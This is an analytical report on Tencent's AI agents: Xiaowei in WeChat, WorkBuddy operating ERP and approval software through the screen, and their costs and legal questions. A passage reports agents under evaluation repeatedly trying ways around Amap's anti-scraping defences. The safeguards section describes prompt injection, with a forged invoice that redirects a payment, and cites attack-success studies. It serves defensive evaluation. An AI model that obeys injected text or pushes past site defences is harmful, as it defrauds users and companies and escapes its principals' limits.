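According to Stanciuc's *WeChat begins testing Xiaowei as Tencent eyes a Q3 AI rollout* (2026), Tencent began testing Xiaowei with some users in late June and aimed for a full public release in the third quarter. The Straits Times' *Can WeChat become China's killer AI app?* (2026) reports that the company confirmed the test that week. Besides opening mini-programs, Xiaowei could search the web, summarise chats and draft replies.

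WeChat did not fully release Xiaowei in the third quarter. In September it was testing another feature with a limited group, which lets one user's Xiaowei contact a friend's, according to TechNode's *WeChat is testing an “AI social” feature that lets two assistants talk* (2026). On 28 October only some users had the main Xiaowei button at the top of the chat list, 钛媒体 reports, although WeChat had by then listed 16 places to start the assistant. The rollout was still gradual in November, when Xiaowei's daily users equalled about 2 percent of WeChat's monthly accounts.

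Development mode had progressed more slowly. As of 28 October, ordinary developers could not yet submit skills for review and, according to the documentation, had to keep the code out of their released versions. This left automatic mode as the only practical option for a small shop. To qualify once submissions open, a skill needs at least 80 points each for service delivery, interaction and performance, and at least 60 for the range of situations it covers. Large partners seem to have had a separate route. Trip.com's Chinese business, Ctrip, had connected its service by mid-April, almost two months before the public announcement.

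钛媒体 also mentions tests by several news outlets in which Xiaowei did fairly well on short tasks such as ordering a coffee, but clearly worse on requests that combined several tasks or needed more than three steps. 钛媒体 doesn't give success rates.

Hy4 has no documented role in how WeChat's AI operates mini-programs. 何 reported in July that Xiaowei runs on WeLM, a language model Tencent developed for it, and uses DeepSeek's latest models for some functions. 钛媒体 named the same models in late October and attributed WeLM to the WeChat team. Both reports came out before the final Hy4, so Tencent could have switched to it later. But the system ran for months without Hy4, so its existence is not evidence of what Hy4 can do.

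The research models don't provide a link to Hy4 either, because POINTS-GUI-G and the UI-Oceanus agents build on Alibaba's Qwen models. In January, WeChat began giving some developers 100 million free tokens on Hunyuan, the model family that includes Hy4. 虎嗅 lists this among the benefits of a programme for makers of AI mini-programs. The tokens are for those developers to use, so the offer doesn't show which model runs Xiaowei.

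### Can developers really decline?

WeChat says that developers can choose whether to join and that their choice doesn't affect a mini-program's existing service. The commentator on 虎嗅 agrees that this is technically true but objects that it protects only a shop's business with its existing customers. Xiaowei will not call a mini-program that hasn't joined. Once people are used to asking the assistant to order coffee, they may never open that shop's mini-program, because the assistant will already have ordered from a competitor.

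WeChat's reply doesn't really answer that objection, because a mini-program can work as before and still lose new customers. The size of the loss depends on how people come to use Xiaowei. It is probably small so far, since only a small share of WeChat's users talk to the assistant on any given day, and not all of them are buying something. Neither 虎嗅 nor 钛媒体 gives traffic figures for mini-programs that have joined or declined to join.

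The commentator also objects to the use of source code. In Apple's comparable system for Siri, app developers declare what their apps can do, so Apple does not need to read the code. WeChat's automatic mode works from the code, which WeChat already has because it reviews and distributes every mini-program. In this mode, developers can't decide how the AI understands their service or presents it to users.

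Joining also has drawbacks, especially for small developers who depend on advertising. If the AI goes through the pages for the user, the user may never see the adverts on them. It may also be hard to tell whether a sale came from the assistant or from the shop's own marketing. 钛媒体 reports that developers have asked whether their existing advertising and tracking will still work, and had received no clear answer by late October. A coffee shop can accept this because it still gets paid for the coffee. A mini-program that offers free bus timetables and earns its money from adverts might do better to stay out, at least until WeChat explains how it would be paid.

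## Operating approval and ERP systems that have no API

WeChat can prepare for its assistant because it reviews and runs every mini-program. No single company does this for business software. A business may have bought its stock program, ERP and approval system from different vendors over twenty years, and anyone automating them has to use whatever access they offer, which is sometimes only the screen. On 20 November 2026, Tencent opened a WorkBuddy feature for such cases.

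### Four ways to fill in the same form

Suppose a company wants to copy approved purchases into its ERP. If the ERP has an API, a short script can send the supplier, item and quantity as named fields, regardless of the screen layout. The company needs the API documentation, an access key, and someone to update the script when the vendor changes the API.

A connector is a ready-made link between an agent and one program. It usually calls an API, but its maker has already written the code, so the customer only has to sign in. That authorisation can expire. In October, Tencent let users take over their computer from a phone, and 凤凰网科技's *腾讯WorkBuddy上线“远程控制”* (2026) listed expired connector authorisations among the interruptions the new function was meant to deal with. A connector also covers only the operations its maker chose, so one that can read orders may be unable to create them.

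Robotic process automation (RPA) uses scripts that replay fixed clicks and keystrokes. A developer specifies every step: open the order screen, put the supplier code in this field, press Tab, type the quantity, click Save. A script may find a field by its position or by the internal name the program gives it. It needs no AI model, costs almost nothing to run and does the same thing every time. It can also close a pop-up if the developer knew it might appear.

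A screen-operating agent needs a login, a view of the screen and a written instruction. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI 中的计算机使用(预览版)*, the documentation for an earlier computer-use model, lists adapting to interface changes among the benefits, and this is the main advantage over RPA. An API is more predictable. It returns data whose fields have fixed meanings, as 新智元's *Claude后台接管电脑，真·赛博替身！人机并行时代来了* points out, while the same "Submit" button can appear on screen in different places and sizes, or behind a pop-up.

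| Method | What it needs | What breaks it | Who keeps it working |
|---|---|---|---|
| API script | a documented interface, an access key, a programmer | a changed interface or a withdrawn key | the company's programmers or a contractor |
| Connector | a supported program and a sign-in | an expired authorisation, a missing operation | the connector's maker |
| RPA script | a fixed procedure on stable screens | a moved or renamed field, an unforeseen window | an RPA developer |
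| Screen-operating agent | a login, control of the screen, a model that can read it | a misread figure, a slow page, a vague instruction | whoever writes the instruction and checks the work |

The maintenance in the last row is easy to underestimate. An agent needs no script repairs after an ERP update, but somebody should still rerun a few known jobs. Unlike RPA, an agent also needs this check after a model update, because a new version may act differently on a screen that hasn't changed.

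The methods also fail differently. An RPA script that looks for a field by name usually stops when the field is gone. An agent looks for something similar, which helps if "Quantity" has become "Qty" and does damage if the closest match is "Quantity on hand". (A script that relies on positions can also type into the wrong field.)

It therefore makes sense to use the screen only when nothing better is available. According to 新智元, Anthropic's Claude tries a connector first, then its built-in browser, and then the screen. Tencent could also reduce the need for clicking by getting more vendors to connect their products, though this wouldn't help with a program whose vendor has closed. In September, Tencent gave more than 100 partners access to WorkBuddy's agent functions, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent Launches WorkBuddy Open Platform With Access to Underlying Agent Capabilities*, though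 the products shown at the launch event were hardware.

RPA and agents can also work together. Cyberdesk, a startup that automates old Windows programs, says in its launch post that it runs fixed steps by default, checks the screen after each one with cheaper vision models, and calls a full computer-use model only when something unexpected appears. The post is a sales pitch with no test behind it, but the design is sensible for a job that a company does thousands of times a year with few surprises.

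### WorkBuddy's computer-use feature

WorkBuddy's computer-control feature can operate desktop programs that have no API, connector or web version, according to 凤凰网科技's *WorkBuddy上线电脑操控能力* (2026). The user names the program and describes the procedure and the expected result in ordinary language. WorkBuddy then reads the screen, clicks, types and scrolls.

快科技's *中国使用量最高AI产品！腾讯WorkBuddy上线电脑操控能力* (2026) gives some of Tencent's examples. WorkBuddy can look up a student in a school's administration system, or fill in the form that records which employee has received a piece of equipment. In a longer example, it finds a delivery in a warehouse system, checks the equipment in a separate asset system and prepares the form for handing it out. The two systems don't exchange data, but both contain the goods-receipt number, so WorkBuddy can use it to find the matching record.

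The feature is in public testing on Windows and macOS and requires version 5.11.0 or later. Users have to switch it on in the settings and grant system permissions, including accessibility and screen recording. On a Mac, the screen recording permission lets an app see the windows of other programs, and the accessibility permission lets it control the mouse and keyboard.

Windows blocks simulated clicks and keystrokes that an ordinary program sends to one running as administrator, according to the documentation for Midscene, another tool for operating software through the screen. The pointer moves to the correct button, but nothing happens and no error appears. The restriction is part of Windows, so it probably applies to WorkBuddy too. This could cause problems because some old business programs run only with administrator rights. Running the agent as administrator would solve the problem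 but also give it more power over the rest of the computer.

WorkBuddy's international version requires Windows 10 or 11, or macOS 10.15 or later, according to Tencent Cloud. A warehouse that keeps a Windows 7 computer because its stock program won't run on anything newer can't install WorkBuddy on it. The warehouse could run WorkBuddy on a newer computer and open the old one's screen in a remote-desktop window, but the agent would then see only a picture of the program, without the list of buttons and fields that an operating system normally provides.

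WorkBuddy operates the program in the background and shows its progress in a small window at the side. In Zhidongxi's WeChat trial, the reporter had to leave the whole computer alone, but users can now write a document or answer messages while WorkBuddy runs, as long as they stay out of the program it is controlling. Clicking there may move the cursor to another field or change the page, and the task may stop. According to 新智元, Claude's comparable feature waits when it detects that the user is typing. Neither precaution protects against a colleague editing the same order from another computer.

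Tencent warns that WorkBuddy reads some programs better than others, as 每日经济新闻's *腾讯WorkBuddy上线电脑操控能力* (2026) reports. Tencent also tells users to check the result in the original system afterwards. None of the three launch reports gives a success rate.

### Is Hy4 doing the clicking?

The launch reports don't name a model either, but Hy4 can very probably run the feature. It has been available in WorkBuddy since 4 November, and the Zhidongxi reporter had already used it there to operate desktop WeChat. The 20 November release presumably made that ability a supported feature that runs in the background.

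But WorkBuddy doesn't necessarily use Hy4 for a given job. 爱范儿's *腾讯 WorkBuddy 入门指南* (2026), a beginner's guide from July, explains that users can switch models beside the box where they type a task, and the tester mostly let WorkBuddy choose. WorkBuddy could also use one model to plan the job and another to find the buttons. Tencent's UI-Mate would suit the second role, although the launch reports don't mention it.

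Demand for Hy4 was so high at launch that some users hit their usage limits on the first day. Tencent added ten times the computing capacity but warned that limits could still apply at busy times, and suggested working in the evening or switching to Hy3 or another model, according to 第一财经's *腾讯：Hy4调用激增，WorkBuddy已十倍扩容* (2026). Hy3 may be a fair substitute for drafting a report, but it can't read a screenshot. For screen work it would need a text description of the window, which an old program may not provide. A company evaluating Hy4 should therefore select it explicitly and check the usage record afterwards.

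### One goods receipt, step by step

Tencent's warehouse example can be extended to an ERP and an approval system. In this hypothetical case, a supplier has delivered nine boxes of power supplies, and the warehouse has recorded them under receipt number RK-1042. The finance department needs an approval form before it can pay. The user gives the agent this instruction:

"Look up goods receipt RK-1042 in the warehouse program. Find its purchase order in the ERP and compare the quantities. Fill in the payment approval form for what arrived, note any difference, and stop before pressing Submit."

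1. The agent opens the warehouse program, types RK-1042 into the search box and opens the record. It notes the supplier, the date, the item code, the quantity (9 boxes) and the order number, PO-7731.
2. It switches to the ERP and searches for PO-7731. Before reading anything else, it checks that the supplier and item code are the same. The order is for 200 pieces at 45 yuan each.
3. The two quantities are in different units, so the agent looks for the pack size and finds 20 pieces to a box. Nine boxes make 180 pieces, which is 20 short.
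4. It opens the approval form and enters the receipt number, the order number, 180 pieces and 8,100 yuan. In the comment field it writes that 20 pieces are missing.
5. It takes another screenshot, compares each field with its notes and stops. The user reads the form and decides whether to submit it.

This might take about 50 steps, or two and a half minutes at UI-Mate's pace.

The comparison in the third step takes more than reading two numbers. An agent that compares 9 with 200 will report a huge shortage. One that ignores the difference and copies the order will request 9,000 yuan, which is 900 too much, on a form that looks normal.

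Stopping before submission fits Tencent's advice that a person should be present for actions such as submitting and paying. But the agent may already have changed something by then, because some systems save each field as soon as the user leaves it, and some lock an order while a form that refers to it is open. A company can check for both behaviors with a test order.

### A moved field, a pop-up and a duplicate number

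Suppose an ERP update inserts a column, "Quantity invoiced", to the left of "Quantity ordered". An RPA script that reads the quantity ordered from the fourth column now gets the wrong number, but an agent that reads the headings should still find the right one. An agent is worth its cost for changes of this kind.

Hy4 can still misread a crowded table. When the DoNews columnist had it number the objects in a picture of an inn, it recognised a bell but listed it under the wrong number. If it made a similar mistake on a ten-line order, it could look for the quantity of power supplies and read the quantity of cables from the line below. Rereading the item code and quantity from the same line would catch the error.

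The approval form has a subtler version of this problem. To save time, an agent may type the quantity, press Tab and type the amount without looking at the screen in between. If an update has put a tax field after the quantity, the 8,100 yuan ends up in that field. The agent should notice the error in the fifth step's screenshot, provided it compares the labels as well as the values.

Pop-ups can be worse because they interrupt an action halfway through. Suppose a prompt to stay signed in appears just as the agent types PO-7731. The keystrokes go to the pop-up and are lost. When the agent closes it, the screen still shows the order that somebody looked up yesterday. This is a valid order page with a supplier and a quantity, so the agent has to notice that the order number at the top is wrong. A slow-loading page can cause the same mistake.

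Other pop-ups require a decision, such as "This order is closed. Reopen it?" Clicking Yes lets the agent continue but also changes the company's records. An RPA script would probably stop here, which is annoying but safer.

A duplicate number is harder to detect because everything on the screen can look right. Many programs restart their numbering each January. If this one does, a search for RK-1042 may return one receipt from 2025 and another from 2026. If the agent opens the older one, it can carry out every later step correctly and produce a form whose fields all agree, but for a delivery the company paid for last year. The final check won't catch the mistake, because the agent compares the form with notes it took from the wrong receipt.

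The user can prevent this by including the supplier and the date in the instruction and telling the agent to stop if more than one record matches. With an API, a programmer could enforce that rule in a line of code, whereas an agent might not follow it.

A colleague may also have already filed a form for RK-1042, which would make the agent's form a duplicate. The instruction above doesn't include a check for this. An experienced clerk would check without being told, because the company once paid a supplier twice. Much of the work in automating such a job, whether with an agent, RPA or API scripts, is finding out what the clerk knows and writing it down.

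### What fifty steps cost

Hy4's list price is 6 yuan per million tokens of new input and 18 yuan per million tokens of output, according to ifanr's review. Input that the server has already processed and cached costs only 0.3 yuan per million. This makes agents much cheaper to run, since they resend almost the whole record of the job at every step.

| Tokens in one step | Price per million | Cost |
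|---|---|---|
| 2,000 new | 6 yuan | 0.0120 yuan |
| 50,000 cached | 0.3 yuan | 0.0150 yuan |
| 300 output | 18 yuan | 0.0054 yuan |
| Total | | 0.0324 yuan |

Fifty steps then cost about 1.6 yuan, or 23 US cents at the exchange rate implied by Tencent's dollar prices. TechNode reports that Tencent Cloud's TokenHub is selling Hy4 at half price until 31 December. That would cut the cost to about 0.8 yuan if the discount also covers cached tokens.

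The prices are Tencent's, but the token counts are assumptions and the number of steps is a guess. The 2,000 new tokens allow for one screenshot of the size used in UI-Mate and a little text. The 300 output tokens allow for a few sentences of reasoning and an action. If the agent adds 2,300 tokens to the record at each step and deletes nothing, the record averages about 56,000 tokens over the job, so the assumed 50,000 is slightly low.

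The estimate depends heavily on the cache, without which the same job would cost about 16 yuan. Many agents delete old screenshots to keep the record short. UI-Mate, for example, keeps the latest five. This can make the job more expensive, because the cache covers the record only up to the first change. After each deletion, the server would have to process perhaps 8,000 tokens again at the full price. If the record otherwise stayed as long as in the table, that would raise the cost of the job to about 3.9 yuan.

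Longer jobs also cost disproportionately more. If the agent deletes nothing, 50 steps cost 1.7 yuan and 100 steps cost 5.2.

Real jobs may use more tokens than the table assumes. When Leiphone's reporter had Hy4 build the engine website in WorkBuddy, it read about 143,500 tokens and wrote about 1,370 per request. Fifty requests of that size would cost about 4 yuan if all but 2,000 of the tokens it read each time were cached. That is probably too high for the goods receipt, since building a website involves far more writing than filling in a form. Tencent has also cited an Artificial Analysis figure of about $0.78 (5.6 yuan) per benchmark task, according to TechNode's *Tencent expands Hy4 inference capacity tenfold as WorkBuddy demand surges* (2026). Those tasks are different too, but together the estimates suggest that a job like the goods receipt costs a few yuan at most if the cache works.

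Staff time matters at least as much as the cost of tokens. Suppose a clerk costs the company 50 yuan an hour and takes five minutes to do the job by hand, which comes to 4.2 yuan. With the agent, the company pays 1.6 yuan for tokens and 1.7 yuan for the two minutes the clerk spends checking the form, so it saves 0.9 yuan per receipt. If the clerk has to redo one form in ten, the saving falls to about 0.5 yuan, and if tokens cost 4 yuan, there is no saving. The clerk still saves some time in each case, which may be what the company wants. But even with cheaper tokens, the company won't save much money per receipt as long as somebody has to check every form.

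RPA, by contrast, costs more to set up and less to run. If a developer charges 10,000 yuan for a script that then runs for free, an agent at 1.6 yuan a job is cheaper for about the first 6,200 receipts. A company with 20 receipts a day would need more than a year to recover the cost of the script, and longer if the script needs repairs. Agents therefore look most attractive for the many low-volume jobs that nobody has found worth automating, and RPA for the few high-volume ones.

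All these figures use the price for programmers who call Hy4 directly. WorkBuddy has its own usage limits, and its free trial of Hy4 ended on 15 November, five days before the computer-use feature came out.

### Dayuan, the assistant inside WeCom

If the company handles its approvals in WeCom, the last part of the job might not need any clicking. WeCom has been testing its own assistant, Dayuan (大圆), since June, separate from the agent in WeChat. Zhang Jun, Tencent's head of public relations, said Dayuan has "grown" inside WeCom and can draw on the user's group chats, documents, meetings, emails and calendar without needing the background explained each time (杨, 2026, *腾讯张军：企业微信即将推出名为“大圆”agent，目前已进入内测阶段*).

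Users open Dayuan by swiping left on any WeCom screen. It can summarise unread messages, help answer a manager's question, write a weekly report from work records and track tasks, according to TechNode's *Enterprise WeChat opens beta testing of AI assistant Dayuan* (2026). The tools TechNode lists are documents, spreadsheets, meetings and the calendar. Neither TechNode nor Zhang lists approvals, but both lists date from the summer, so Tencent may have added approvals since.

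Early accounts differ on how much Dayuan does by itself. In June, 黄 wrote in *企业微信Agent内测悄启 主打企业提效经营* that it mostly answered questions, unlike the new assistants in WeChat and Alipay, which carry out tasks. A few days later, a reporter for 智东西 found that it could also do some of the work. In *企业微信Agent一手实测！3小时干了我一周的活* (2026), the reporter used eight prompts to prepare a mid-year performance review for an operations job. Dayuan set up a group chat, collected figures on nearly 200 customer groups, went through emails and put the results into documents. This took three hours, compared with the reporter's estimate of a week of spare moments.

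Dayuan works within the permissions the user already has in WeCom, and the reporter found that these ruled out quite a few tasks. Users can also give it a screenshot, but in the descriptions of the test it only analyses the picture and doesn't click on anything.

For the goods receipt, Dayuan could find the message in which the supplier explained the missing box, but WorkBuddy would still have to look up the order in a separate ERP unless the company had connected that ERP to Dayuan. If Tencent does let Dayuan fill in approval forms, Dayuan can do so through WeCom's internal functions, much as Xiaowei calls a shop's skills. An agent would still have to operate another vendor's approval system through the screen.

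### Evidence from ERP software

Tencent has connected WorkBuddy to its internal ERP through interfaces that its own engineers built, so the deployment doesn't show that an agent can work without them. The headline figure in IT168's article about the deployment, nine billion task requests, covers all of WorkBuddy and measures usage rather than accuracy.

Of the tests discussed so far, UI-Mate's long office tasks are closest to this work, since agents had to operate through the screen and often across several applications. Even GPT-5.6-Sol failed more than a quarter of them. UI-Mate-9B often completed most of a task, but that is little use in accounting, where a wrong amount makes the whole payment form wrong even if its other four fields are correct.

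A company could learn more by testing the agent on its own records than from any of these scores. It could have the agent process 100 old goods receipts, for which the correct forms are known, in a test copy of the ERP. The sample should include short deliveries, duplicate numbers and closed orders. For each receipt, the company would record whether the form was right and, if not, whether the agent had stopped to ask or had presented the wrong form as finished. Wrong forms presented as finished matter most, because a busy clerk may approve them.

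If the agent makes no mistakes in 100 receipts, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 percent (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval). At 20 receipts a day, that would mean about three wrong forms in a five-day week.

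## Mistakes, hidden instructions and safeguards

An incorrect form does no harm in a test copy of the ERP. In the live system, however, the agent works in a clerk's signed-in account, and the software can't distinguish its actions from the clerk's. If the agent presses Approve, the approval history shows the clerk's name, and customers assume the clerk wrote any message the agent sends.

The harm from a mistake depends on which action Hy4 takes. A clerk can correct a saved draft, but reversing a payment may need the recipient's cooperation, restoring a deleted record may need a backup, and a message can't be undone once a customer has read it. Hy4 has already acted publicly in someone's account on a small scale, when it posted a comment in WeChat by itself in Zhidongxi's trial, carried by 凤凰网. It was slow, but its clicks were accurate.

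### Three causes of failure

In a variation of the goods receipt example, the company also lets the agent submit the payment request. The supplier has delivered 180 power supplies and is owed 8,100 yuan.

The agent may misread the screen. If a form lists two suppliers with nearly the same name, the agent could select the wrong one and send money to the wrong company, even if its plan was correct. Hy4 made a persistent visual mistake when Zhidongxi's reporter had it model Tencent's penguin mascot. The left eye in the reference picture was a white upright oval, but Hy4 made it a black curved line in several versions, until it enlarged the picture four and then eight times. Enlarging a crowded table would help in the same way, but the agent needs a reason to look again. In the penguin test, the reporter was pointing out the differences.

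An agent can also read everything correctly but misunderstand the task. For example, a user might write "sort out the shortage with the supplier", wanting the agent to ask when the missing 20 pieces will arrive, but the agent cancels them. A clearer instruction would prevent this mistake, but better vision wouldn't, because the agent clicked everything it meant to click.

An agent may also pursue its goal past a limit the user would have respected. In October, 钛媒体 reported that agents Tencent was evaluating had tried one method after another to get data on Chengdu Zoo from the map service Amap, which has defences against automated collection. Zhidongxi's reporter found that Hy4 in WorkBuddy rarely acted on its own initiative, though that impression comes from a few trials.

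In a prompt injection attack, someone places text in a page, file or message so that the agent will mistake it for an instruction from its user. Suppose a fraudster alters the supplier's invoice to include an instruction for automated systems to use a new bank account. The agent has to read the invoice to do its job, and it copies the new account into the form. The same instruction could appear in a WeChat message or on a web page.

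The user's instruction, the invoice and the screenshots all reach the model as tokens in one context window. The model has learned in training which of them to obey, but no fixed rule separates them. Using the command line as well as the screen may also give attackers more places to hide instructions. On screen, an agent sees roughly what a clerk sees, but a command that extracts an invoice's text may return words too small or faint for a clerk to notice.

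### How often prompt injection works

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, which *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) defines as the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's target action. The study also measures utility, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes. Both measures matter because an agent that refused every task would resist every attack but complete no ordinary tasks.

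*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which people attacked agents that used computers, wrote code or called tools. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its visible reply met further conditions, such as not revealing the injection. Attackers succeeded in 3.13 percent of the computer-use chats. The rate was 1.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The margin of error implies about 38,000 chats, but they covered only eight scenarios, so the average might be quite different with another eight.

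An attack success rate of 3.13 percent is not very reassuring if the attacker can try again. With 20 independent attempts at that rate, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9687²⁰, or about 47 percent.

Attackers can also learn from their failures. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven models as browser agents on 1,024 tasks. The researchers began each task with a fixed injection. If it failed, they adapted it and tried again, up to 64 attempts in all, until a program confirmed that the attack had worked. These are the results for six of the models:

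| Model | Original injection | After adaptation | After adaptation, attacks that had to change something in an application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

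Five of the original injections worked against GPT-5.5, and 668 worked after adaptation. A developer who tested the model only with the original texts would have thought it almost immune. The last column is the most relevant to payments. Most of the other attacks only had to change the agent's answer, but a changed answer can still do harm if it leads a clerk to approve a purchase.

Allowing 64 attempts is fair because Hy4's weights are public. An attacker can test them on a private copy and send only the version that worked, so a finance department that would notice 64 strange invoices receives only one. These tests would be imperfect because WorkBuddy surrounds the model with its own instructions and checks.

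Injected text is especially effective when it fits the user's task. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compared injections with a fixed target and injections that pushed the agent towards a wrong result close to the user's task. On AgentDyn, one of the two sets of tasks, injections with a fixed target never worked against Claude Opus 5, GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. Those close to the task worked on the first attempt in 6.2, 16.0 and 14.7 percent of cases, respectively, and within three attempts in 16.5, 41.0 and 35.3 percent. These rates include only cases in which the agent reached the injected text. A changed account number on a real invoice is similarly close to the user's task and does not look like an attack.

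Vague instructions also seem to make agents easier to hijack. *AutoDojo* (2026), a test that generates its own attacks, grouped tasks by how much the user left the agent to decide. On banking tasks, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7 percent of the time when the user left the action open and 13.9 percent when the user specified everything. The groups were small, but the ordering mostly held in the other settings. "Pay 8,100 yuan to the account we have on file" is therefore a safer instruction than "follow the instructions in the invoice".

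None of these tests included Hy4, and the last two used agents that call tools instead of operating a screen. Until someone tests Hy4, a company would be wise to assume that it is about as easy to hijack as GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, which are also recent Chinese models.

### Hy4's system card

凤凰网 reports that Tencent published a system card with Hy4's weights, covering the safety evaluation methods, results and known risks. Neither its report nor TechNode's mentions a test of computer use or prompt injection.

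At launch, Tencent said its approach to responsible release would focus on cybersecurity and biological safety. *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) reports that Tencent limited the model's cybersecurity training data to reduce misuse. According to Zhidongxi's article, Tencent kept material on fixing vulnerabilities and on writing proofs of concept, which are short programs that demonstrate a flaw, but removed material on exploiting flaws, reverse engineering and breaking into systems. In biology, Tencent's experts reviewed records of the model's work and found that it knew the basics well but had limited ability to turn them into workable experiments.

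These measures address people who deliberately use Hy4 to cause harm. They do little to protect a user whose agent reads a forged invoice, because entering the wrong account number takes no hacking skill. They might limit the damage if the injected instructions were to attack other computers.

A company planning to let Hy4 handle payments should check the model card for an attack success rate on screen tasks and the number of attempts the attackers had. If the card gives no rate, the company needs to run its own test, for instance by adding a few doctored invoices to its sample of old goods receipts.

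### What each safeguard stops

No single safeguard covers all three causes of failure:

| Safeguard | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | damage to the computer's other files and programs | a wrong payment in an online account |
| Limited permissions | actions the job doesn't need, such as deletion | a wrong value in an action it does need |
| Separate agent account | use of the clerk's other rights, doubt about who acted | mistakes within the agent's own rights |
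| Injection filter | familiar attacks | adapted attacks, misreadings, misunderstandings |
| Confirmation | an irreversible step that looks wrong | a step that looks right |
| Log | nothing at the time, but it helps to find and repair errors | anything done outside the logged programs |
| Review of the result | a wrong record that someone can still correct | side effects elsewhere, such as a message |

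A sandbox keeps a bad script run by an agent from wiping the clerk's files. But the ERP system is outside the sandbox, so once the agent signs in, any payments it makes there are real. WorkBuddy's computer control operates programs on the user's own machine, which gives it more access but removes much of the sandbox's protection.

Limited permissions are probably the most dependable safeguard, because they work even when the model is completely fooled. For the goods receipt, the agent needs to read the warehouse program and the ERP and to save a draft in the approval system. If its account lacks permission to submit the draft, no text on an invoice can make the agent do so. However, an old ERP may offer only a few broad roles, so that anyone who can look up an order can also change it.

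Giving the agent its own account makes such limits practical. The company can reduce the agent's rights without reducing the clerk's, see in the history which entries the agent made, and switch the account off if something goes wrong. Many systems require an extra paid licence for this, and in a personal WeChat account the agent has to act as the account's owner. The company should also keep the agent from both requesting and approving the same purchase, since approval systems exist largely to have two people check the spending.

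Filters that look for injected instructions before the model acts on them can also stop an agent from completing ordinary tasks. *AutoDojo* tested a filter called PIGuard with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The filter cut the success rate of fixed attacks from under 10 percent to zero, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 89.5 to 54.4 percent. Attacks adapted to the filter still succeeded 8.2 percent of the time overall and 13.2 percent of the time on banking tasks.

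Checking the finished form is not enough to rule out an attack. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) found that attacks succeeded in a substantial share of the runs in which the agent fully completed the user's task. An agent could fill in the payment form correctly and also forward the supplier's price list to a stranger. A reviewer who saw only the form would miss this, but a reviewer who also read a log of every program opened and every message sent would find it.

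### Confirmations and routine clicks

WorkBuddy relies heavily on user supervision. According to 凤凰网科技, Tencent advises users to stay present and check in real time when the agent logs in, grants an authorisation, pays, submits or deletes. Tencent also advises them to check the result in the original system afterwards. This second check is important because the agent's own summary may repeat its mistake, such as a misread quantity.

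Some WorkBuddy operations wait for a person to confirm them, and since August users have been able to confirm or stop a task from a phone, IT168 reports. The remote-control function added in October also shows each step on the phone. Tencent says the connection is encrypted, records no input and saves no images of the screen, according to 凤凰网科技. This is good for privacy, but the remote view then leaves nothing to inspect later.

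This advice is hard to reconcile with WorkBuddy's main attraction, which is that it runs in the background while people do something else. Those people are not really present in the sense that Tencent means. Someone who confirms a payment on a phone between two meetings may see only a request to continue.

A common objection to confirmation requests is that people who see many of them stop reading them. Suppose a clerk handles 20 receipts a day and the agent asks for confirmation four times per receipt, or 80 times a day. If one receipt in 50 contains an error that shows up in one request, the clerk sees one bad request in 200, or about one every two and a half days. The clerk learns from the other 199 that clicking Yes is fine.

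Many more errors can get through when a clerk stops paying close attention. If a careful clerk catches nine errors in ten, one receipt in 500 goes through wrong, compared with about one in 71 if a hurried clerk catches three in ten. These catch rates are illustrative, and it is hard to say how quickly the habit develops with a desktop agent or how much it depends on the design of the request.

Fewer, more informative confirmations should help. The agent needs permission to pay, but not to open the warehouse program. The payment request should show the recipient, account number and amount, with a warning if the account differs from the one in the company's supplier list. Ordinary software should make this comparison, because an agent that has accepted the forged account may also report that everything matches.

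Ordinary software should also determine when the agent stops to ask a person. In *ProSoftArena*, GPT-5 rarely called an expert when doing so was optional. An agent that has misunderstood a task usually has no sign of the error, so it won't stop at the right moment. A fixed rule, such as stopping before every payment to a new account, works whether or not the agent has understood the task.

### Who answers for the agent's act

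Chinese law already has general rules for software that acts for people. Article 48 of the E-Commerce Law, in force since 2019, binds a party to contracts it concludes or performs through an automated system. If an agent orders ten lattes instead of one, the user can't simply argue that the software did it. The Civil Code allows a court to cancel a transaction based on a serious misunderstanding, but few people would sue over such a small purchase.

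The E-Commerce Law also requires sellers to let users correct input errors before they submit an order, and requires users to check the amount and recipient before issuing a payment instruction. Both provisions assume that a person is looking at the screen, which is another reason to follow WorkBuddy's advice.

Article 57 is harder to apply to prompt injection. It makes the payment provider bear the loss from an unauthorised payment unless the provider can prove that the user was at fault. A user who lets an agent pay a supplier has authorised a payment, but not one to a fraudster's account. The article doesn't settle whether such a payment counts as unauthorised, or whether the user was at fault for leaving the agent alone with the payment screen.

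Under Article 21 of the Personal Information Protection Law, a company that has another firm process personal data on its behalf must agree with that firm on the purpose, duration, method and protective measures, and must supervise the work. A business whose agent sends screenshots of customer records to Tencent's servers probably needs such an agreement. If it runs Hy4 on its own machines, it doesn't need one with Tencent for that processing, but it must still protect the data.

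## Tencent's plans for WeChat and what commentators infer from Hy4

Tencent has presented Hy4's computer use mainly as a way to operate professional software and carry out long tasks across applications. The launch wording relayed by DoNews mentions Blender and CAD, but not mini-programs, approval systems or ERP. The claim that Hy4 will let Tencent automate all three is an inference drawn from several articles, some of which were about other models and were written months before the final Hy4 came out.

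### Four commentaries

Wang Zhiyuan (王智远), the commentator on 虎嗅 who traced WeChat's automatic mode to three research papers, gives the fullest account of how an AI could operate mini-programs. Wang's article of 9 June starts from the problem that there are millions of mini-programs, and the same "Order" button looks different and sits in a different place in each. Wang cites WeChat's announcement, its terms of service and its researchers' papers, but they all concern WeChat's own AI.

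STAR Market Daily reported on the same scheme that day. Crossing the River's *4 Million Mini-Programs, One AI Agent* summarises the report in English and describes WeChat as building infrastructure for all of digital life, not a chatbot. This claim is about WeChat's ambitions and doesn't depend on any particular model.

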